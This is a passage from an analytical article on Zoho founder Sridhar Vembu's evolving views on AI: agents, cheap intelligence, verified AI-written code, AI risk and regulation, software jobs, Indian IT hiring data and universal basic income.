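3. detecting spam, phishing and fraud
4. analysing security threats
5. finding patterns in business, financial, legal, medical and engineering data
6. helping programmers to write and debug code
7. writing marketing material, though he warned that consumers would recognise careless work as "AI slop"

Many of these, he noted, were older than LLMs and used to be called machine learning. He was most excited about security analysis, pattern-finding and help for programmers. He called autonomous agents "vastly overhyped" and compared them to self-driving cars, where there was hype but engineers were also making steady progress.

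The list was conservative even then, because it left out summarising documents and answering questions about them, two of the main tasks Zoho was training Zia LLM to do. In August 2025 Vembu described himself as a "moderate to heavy" AI user with two or three sessions a day, according to NDTV's *Unwise For A Human To Copy Paste AI Text* (2025), though he thought AI could slow people down if they used it badly. In December he told Fortune India that the hype about AI taking over all software jobs had cooled, and that such a takeover would not happen "immediately".

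Vembu changed his mind within weeks. On 8 January 2026 he wrote that an experienced engineer on his team had shown him a security tool for machine code, the low-level instructions a processor runs. The engineer had built it with AI in his spare time in about a month, and Vembu was "blown away by the depth and breadth of the tool", Storyboard18 reported. In February he cited more examples, including an Anthropic project, according to Business Today's *I include myself* (2026). By October he was warning that one person with AI could do the work of ten in any job done on a computer (Prokerala's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now*).

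Vembu gave a reason for the change, though he never formally withdrew what he had said about agents. One tool built by one skilled engineer is weak evidence, but Vembu drew the right conclusion from it. His comparison of agents with self-driving cars had gone out of date in under two years, given what the leading models could do by late 2026.

### AGI and cheap intelligence

Vembu has said less about AGI than the headlines suggest. In February 2025 he approvingly cited Nadella's caution. On 15 July 2026 the Hindustan Times article *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu says AI is the 'only technology that will matter'* reported him saying that AI will eventually reinvent and greatly improve every other technology. That is a strong claim about AI's importance, but specialised systems could make it true without any of them being superhuman in every respect.

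It fits awkwardly with his June pyramid argument, which prioritized the layers beneath AI over an Indian LLM. If AI will remake semiconductors, components and industrial software, access to the best AI matters for all of them. He could answer that improving these layers with AI still requires people who understand them, and that a country can download an open model to do it.

In October 2026, webindia123's *Cheaper cost for superintelligence could empower cyber attackers, but also strengthen defence* reported Vembu's remarks on the falling price of AI. "Superintelligence" may be the reporter's word, as Vembu talks about "cheap tokens" in the quoted remarks. He had made the same point about price at the AI Impact Summit in February, where he said that AI and intelligence would become a commodity and that the challenge lay in better algorithms (Republic Business). Also that month, he praised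 Sarvam AI for building good models with less computing, because "the earth cannot afford today's AI energy footprint" (Business Today, 2026).

Vembu's belief that AI will become cheap links his optimism about the technology to his pessimism about the investment. If many companies can supply equally good AI, competition will push the price down and users will get most of the benefit, while those who paid for the data centres struggle to recover their money. The weakness in this argument is that people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Zoho's own AI bill was rising in 2026, even as Vembu was predicting ever cheaper tokens.

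### Code that can be checked

In June 2026 Vembu sided with IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna, who had questioned whether the economics of the data-centre boom justified the spending. According to Rediff, Vembu listed what Zoho was paying for instead, including data curation, reinforcement learning and compilers. Data curation means selecting and cleaning the text on which a model trains. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Vembu called compilers the most crucial item. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor and can reject code that breaks certain rules, so Zoho wants to use it to verify AI-written code. The items are probably connected, since whether a compiler accepts the code can also serve as the score in reinforcement learning.

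Vembu had been talking about verifiable AI-written software since at least September 2025, when Bellamkonda interviewed him. On 8 October 2026, at a cybersecurity event organised with the Indian Army, he applied the idea to national defence. He said cheap AI helps attackers find flaws, so defenders must find them first. He compared the usual cycle of finding and fixing flaws to whack-a-mole and proposed ending it by proving that a program has no exploitable flaws. An LLM would write the code, a verification step would check it before release, and information from the running program would go back to the model, which would write an improved version. India would build the tools for this loop and train cheaper models for it.

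A proof is much stronger than a test. Suppose a program sets aside room for 100 characters of a user's name. If someone enters 5,000 and the program doesn't check the length, the extra characters can overwrite other memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control. A tester who tries a few dozen names may never notice. A proof has to show that no input can cause the overflow, and a small, trusted program can check each step of it.

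The plan therefore suits cheap models. The checker rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so a model can fail 50 times and still be useful if it succeeds on the 51st. Such proofs used to take specialists years for a single large program, and by late 2026 AI had made them much cheaper. But models of the size Zoho has trained may not be able to write them, and extra attempts don't help when a proof is beyond a model's ability.

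Vembu promised too much when he spoke of proving that "no vulnerabilities exist". A proof covers only the properties someone has written down, and that list can be incomplete. It also can't stop an employee from giving away a password or an administrator from granting the wrong permissions. India would have to rewrite or verify vast amounts of existing software before the benefits reached most of its systems. Vembu also said India was "very strong in the code and verification part", which is easier to accept for code than for verification. Indian IT companies have long experience of testing, but formal proof is a different and much rarer skill.

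### AI risk and regulation

In April 2023, Vembu warned about AI in an open letter with Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the software-industry group iSPIRT. They wrote that powerful AI could have "chaotic – and potentially catastrophic – consequences for humanity", and that its developers could not explain some of its abilities, according to Metro Vaartha's *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity*. They cited a call by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and advised India to use that time to draw up its own plan for AI.

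Vembu's advice to the government focused on ownership. He wanted "strict openness requirements on AI technology" and thought the government should call the bluff of any foreign providers that threatened to leave India, as he expected some would (Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It*). "No monopolies, no toll gates!" he added. If a "magical AI" produced everything without human labour, he argued, the question would be who owned it and whether they could charge everyone else rent. That December he warned of "digital colonisation" and recommended smaller models built for particular needs, as Anand reported. In February 2026 he still described centralised control of AI as the dystopian outcome.

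His remedy, openness, addresses that danger better than the catastrophe in the letter. Openness makes it harder for one company to control AI, but it also permanently gives capable models to people who want to do harm. By October 2026 Vembu assumed that attackers would have cheap, powerful AI, and he relied on defenders to use it better. That may work in software, where defenders can fix a flaw in every copy of a program within days. It is less convincing for other misuse, such as help with making a biological weapon, because a defence can take years to develop.

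## Vembu on AI and jobs, and Zoho's own hiring

Vembu expects AI to reduce the number of people who earn a living at a computer. By October 2026 he was saying that AI lets one person do the work of several, and that companies are spending money on AI and data centres that they would once have spent on new staff. He also said that new jobs would partly offset these losses, because cheaper software work would attract customers who could not afford it before.

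Asianet Newsable reported in March 2025 that Vembu was pessimistic about software jobs "even before accounting for AI", because the easy money that had hidden the industry's inefficiency was gone. A month later he wrote that these inefficiencies had built up during a long asset bubble and that "our jobs came to depend on them" (Outlook Business, *Indian IT Slowdown*). By August he was citing AI and automation as reasons Zoho was hiring less (IANS, *Be cautious with huge education loans as AI transforms jobs*). He mentioned a student who had borrowed ₹7 million (about $80,000) at 12 per cent. The interest comes to ₹840,000 a year, more than twice what a large Indian IT company typically pays a new graduate.

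### One person doing the work of ten

In 2025 Vembu also warned programmers not to take their high pay for granted. Programmers are paid well because they are scarce, and they become less scarce if each can produce much more.

On 6 February 2026 he went further and advised people who write code for a living to start considering "alternative livelihoods". He included himself, and said he meant it with "calm acceptance and embrace". According to South First's *Vembu's 'alternative livelihoods' warning jolts coders* (2026), his examples were a C compiler written by AI and an app for the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, that someone with no coding knowledge had reportedly built with AI. He offered no employment data. On 29 October he extended the warning to "any job performed on the computer", where one person with AI might do the work of ten. IANS reported that he said this would not leave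 90 per cent of such workers with nothing to do, but that he expected a "painful rebalancing".

The effect on employment depends on how much more work customers buy. If each person produces k times as much and customers buy d times as much, then

share of jobs that remain = d / k

When one person does the work of ten, employment stays level only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy four times as much, 40 per cent of the jobs remain.

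The result is the same when measured in money. If the price of a piece of software work falls to a tenth and customers buy four times as much, they spend 40 per cent of what they spent before, which pays for 40 per cent of the staff at unchanged salaries. The number of jobs depends on how much customers spend, how much of that goes to wages, and how high the wages are. Lower pay could save some jobs, so the 2025 warning about pay and the later warnings about jobs describe two possible effects of the same pressure.

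### New buyers for cheaper work

For the remaining jobs, Vembu hopes that industries that could not afford software engineers or digital marketers "could afford them now". A wholesaler that tracks its stock in spreadsheets, for example, might turn down a proper system at ₹2 million but buy one at ₹200,000. Vembu has not estimated how many such customers exist. At the AI Impact Summit in February, he said AI would create jobs but nobody knew where, and that India needed many entrepreneurs to find out, according to Free Press Journal's *'Jobs Are Going to Be Created. We Just Don't Know Where'*. He also thought the way companies sell packaged software might change, which he called a challenge for companies like Zoho.

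He was gloomier on 2 August. Free Press Journal reported his view that the world already has too much software and may not need much more. That is hard to reconcile with his October post unless the surplus is at large companies and the unmet need is at small ones. This is plausible, since a bank may already pay for hundreds of programs while a village clinic has none. But small customers spend little, so it would take 500 wholesalers paying ₹200,000 each to replace one ₹100 million contract from a bank.

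### Servers instead of staff

In the same August post, Vembu wrote that money for new employees was now going to AI and data centres, and blamed "the steep rise in server and memory prices" (Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why AI Is Not Creating New IT Jobs* (2026)). Large and mid-sized customers were also moving their IT budgets to AI, which left less for software services.

In his 13 October post announcing the pay freeze and smaller marketing budget, Vembu said server prices had quadrupled while AI use was increasing rapidly. Zoho had not increased its staff for 18 months. He apologised to employees for the lack of a pay rise and promised to "work hard to avoid mass layoffs", though he called the outlook for software jobs "grim". He said the next three to five years would determine whether Zoho's reinvention had worked (IANS).

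The pay freeze and the marketing cut are evidence of higher costs, but weak evidence about whether AI is replacing Zoho's workers. Zoho runs its customers' email and business records in its own data centres, so it would face higher server prices even if none of its employees used AI. At four times the price, machines that used to cost ₹100 crore cost ₹400 crore, and the extra ₹300 crore would pay 1,500 engineers ₹2 million each for a year. Zoho's Nathu La server can offset only a small part of such an increase, even if it saves as much as the company claims.

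The halt in staff growth is better evidence that AI is replacing workers. Zoho's revenue grew by 20 per cent in 2025, but its headcount did not grow for most of the year, so revenue per employee rose. AI tools may be the reason, but higher prices or spare capacity from earlier hiring would have the same effect.

The timing also suggests more than one cause. Zoho stopped growing its staff in April 2025, eighteen months before the October post, but memory prices began their steep climb only later that year. They can't explain why the pause began, though they may explain why it has continued. In April, Zoho had just finished a year of falling profit, and Vembu was already pessimistic about the market. If server prices fall and Zoho resumes hiring, cost will look like the main reason for the long pause. If revenue keeps growing and headcount doesn't, substitution will be the more likely explanation.

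### Answering for results

Many programmers objected to the February post. Akshay Saini, who teaches software development, called it bold but premature, because engineers also choose which problems to solve, design the system, debug it and take responsibility when it fails. The writer Arnab Ray pointed out that compilers had already replaced most hand-written machine-level code, and that programmers had moved on to other work. Raghu Ram Mahamkali, who runs an AI company and wrote the South First article, concluded that the job was shifting "from generating code to owning outcomes".

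By their argument, demand has to grow far less to preserve jobs. Suppose writing code takes up 40 per cent of an engineer's time and AI makes that part ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, with 60 hours for other tasks and 4 for coding. A company then needs 64 per cent of its engineers for the same work, and employment holds if customers buy about 56 per cent more, which is far more achievable than a tenfold increase.

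The estimate holds only if AI does not reduce the other 60 hours. In February Mahamkali could argue that the cost of proving code correct was falling much more slowly than the cost of drafting it. By late 2026 AI was also doing a good deal of testing, debugging and formal proof, which weakened this argument. Clients will still want someone to take responsibility for failures, but one engineer can be responsible for software that ten used to build. The actor and entrepreneur Arvind Swamy similarly argued in support of Vembu that engineering would survive but the business model based on headcount would not.

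### Indian IT employment in 2026

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The increase looks larger because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people the year before. In *Could AI usher in the advent of Universal Basic Income for India?*, Labroo put the five companies' net hiring over the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year at 17 people.

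Three of the companies reported the following figures for the quarter to September 2026. The staff figures come from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026), EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) and Prokerala's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). The revenue figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

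| Company | Staff on 30 September | Added in the quarter | Staff growth | Revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | 4,258 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | 4,480 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | 6,450 | 2.9% | 2.3% |

At all three companies, headcount grew slightly faster than revenue. If AI were already letting one employee replace several, revenue should have grown faster than headcount, unless the companies were also charging less for each piece of work. A single quarter can mislead, particularly one in which many new graduates start work. Over the full year, Infosys added only 551 people.

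Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight blamed weak demand. He described the link between revenue and headcount as "largely still linear", meaning the companies still need more people to earn more money. Advertised tech openings in India had fallen to a 28-month low in June, and The Week's *India's active tech talent demand hits 28-month low in June* (2026) attributed this largely to changes in the United States, the industry's main market. But AI could itself be contributing to the weak demand if clients are paying for it by cutting their outsourcing budgets, as Vembu argued in August.

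AI's effect is clearer in who is losing work. Neeti Sharma of the staffing company TeamLease Digital said companies were laying off more people with five to 12 years' experience than they were replacing, particularly in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, where AI reduces routine work. Infosys hired 8,000 new graduates in the half-year while its total staff grew by about 4,500, so departures of experienced staff exceeded hires by roughly 3,500. Mahamkali had expected fewer entry-level jobs, but at these companies mid-career staff in routine roles have so far fared worse, perhaps partly because new graduates are cheaper.

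Vembu's claim that money for new staff is going to servers fits Zoho better than the large outsourcing companies, which mostly work on their clients' systems and do not have to house them. TCS and Infosys kept their operating margins at 24 and 21 per cent, and Dhruvaraj, in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (2026), credited AI-led productivity measures, among other things. HCLTech lost 3,292 employees between April and June and approved ₹3,500 crore for AI data centres, according to ANI's *HCLTech Workforce Declines 3,292 in Q1* (2026). That is consistent with Vembu's claim, but the company hired more people in the next quarter than in any of the previous 15.

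Wider counts are worse than those of the five big companies. The staffing firm Xpheno found that IT and engineering headcount at major tech companies had fallen by 3 per cent in 2026, according to Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires* (2026). Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) reports that layoffs had affected more than 18,000 tech jobs in India by early December. That is about 0.2 per cent of the more than 9 million technology and customer-service workers counted in NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025). But layoff totals leave out people whom companies never hired, and slow hiring is the main thing Vembu reports at Zoho. The figures fit an industry that has nearly stopped growing, with AI removing some routine roles. They show nothing close to one person replacing ten. Vembu described that in October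 as a growing risk, and a year of data can't rule it out.

### Universal basic income and the alternative

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. On 2 August 2026 Vembu noted that some people see it as the answer to lost jobs. He said that Indian welfare schemes already contain elements of it and that political pressure to expand them would grow. He left open whether there was a better alternative. On 12 October he called UBI "unimaginative and dystopian", as Rediff reported in *Sridhar Vembu Calls Universal Basic Income 'Dystopian'* (2026).

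The two statements do not conflict, because in August he predicted what voters would demand without endorsing it. Two days after that post, he wrote about how to avoid "the UBI hell". In April he had used the word "dystopian" for Elon Musk's proposal that the US government send out cheques for a "universal high income" (Business Today's *AI impact* (2026)).

His objection comes partly from his long-standing worry about monopoly. He argues that competition would drive down the price of goods that AI made with almost no labour, and that people would need large state payments only if governments let monopolies keep prices high. In an earlier post, which a forum user copied under the title *Sridhar Vembu of ZOHO has a unique take on AI growth*, he compared such goods to air, which is free and which nobody complains about. The argument works for things AI can make abundant, but not for land or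 housing in a crowded city. Someone with no income also couldn't afford even cheap food.

He also thinks people have plenty of work to do, which he groups under "nature, nurture, culture and scripture": restoring soil and water, bringing up children and caring for the old, making music and keeping up festivals, and practising spiritual traditions. In Business Today's *Swiss teacher can buy an iPhone in days, Indian teacher needs months* (2026), he explained how India could pay for this work. Switzerland makes advanced products that other countries want, so it can import phones on good terms, and it chooses to pay its teachers well. A region without such products has to borrow to import technology. His plan therefore puts research first and uses the income from it to support teachers, farmers, nurses, artists and priests. His rural development work is based on the same idea. Later in August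 he wrote that "the entire purpose of profit" is to sustain these activities (Business Today's *Profit-driven world is dystopian, says Zoho's Sridhar Vembu* (2026)).

Someone still has to move the money from technology companies to farmers and priests, through taxes, donations or higher prices for their work, so the plan resembles UBI more than Vembu makes it sound. It would cost less than UBI because it pays only the people who do the work. Paying a million people ₹25,000 a month would cost ₹30,000 crore a year, while giving a billion adults just ₹1,000 a month would cost 40 times as much. But even ₹30,000 crore is more than nine times Zoho's annual profit, so voluntary support from companies would cover only a small part of it. Arindam Banerjee, a manager at the Indian IT company Persistent Systems, replied to Vembu that he agreed in theory but could not see how the whole world could put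 the idea into practice.

India already has many people in the kinds of work Vembu recommends, and most of them earn little. The Isaac Centre for Public Policy at Ashoka University noted in *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it* (2026) that many new jobs were in low-productivity farming or informal services, and called for productive work outside agriculture. Vembu could reply that his plan would use income from research to raise pay in those jobs. But the plan would then depend on that income, and he also believes that AI threatens most intellectual work. If AI can do much of the research too, skilled engineers alone will not give a region good terms of trade. It will need something its competitors can't easily copy, such as a specialised factory or years of experience with a difficult manufacturing process.
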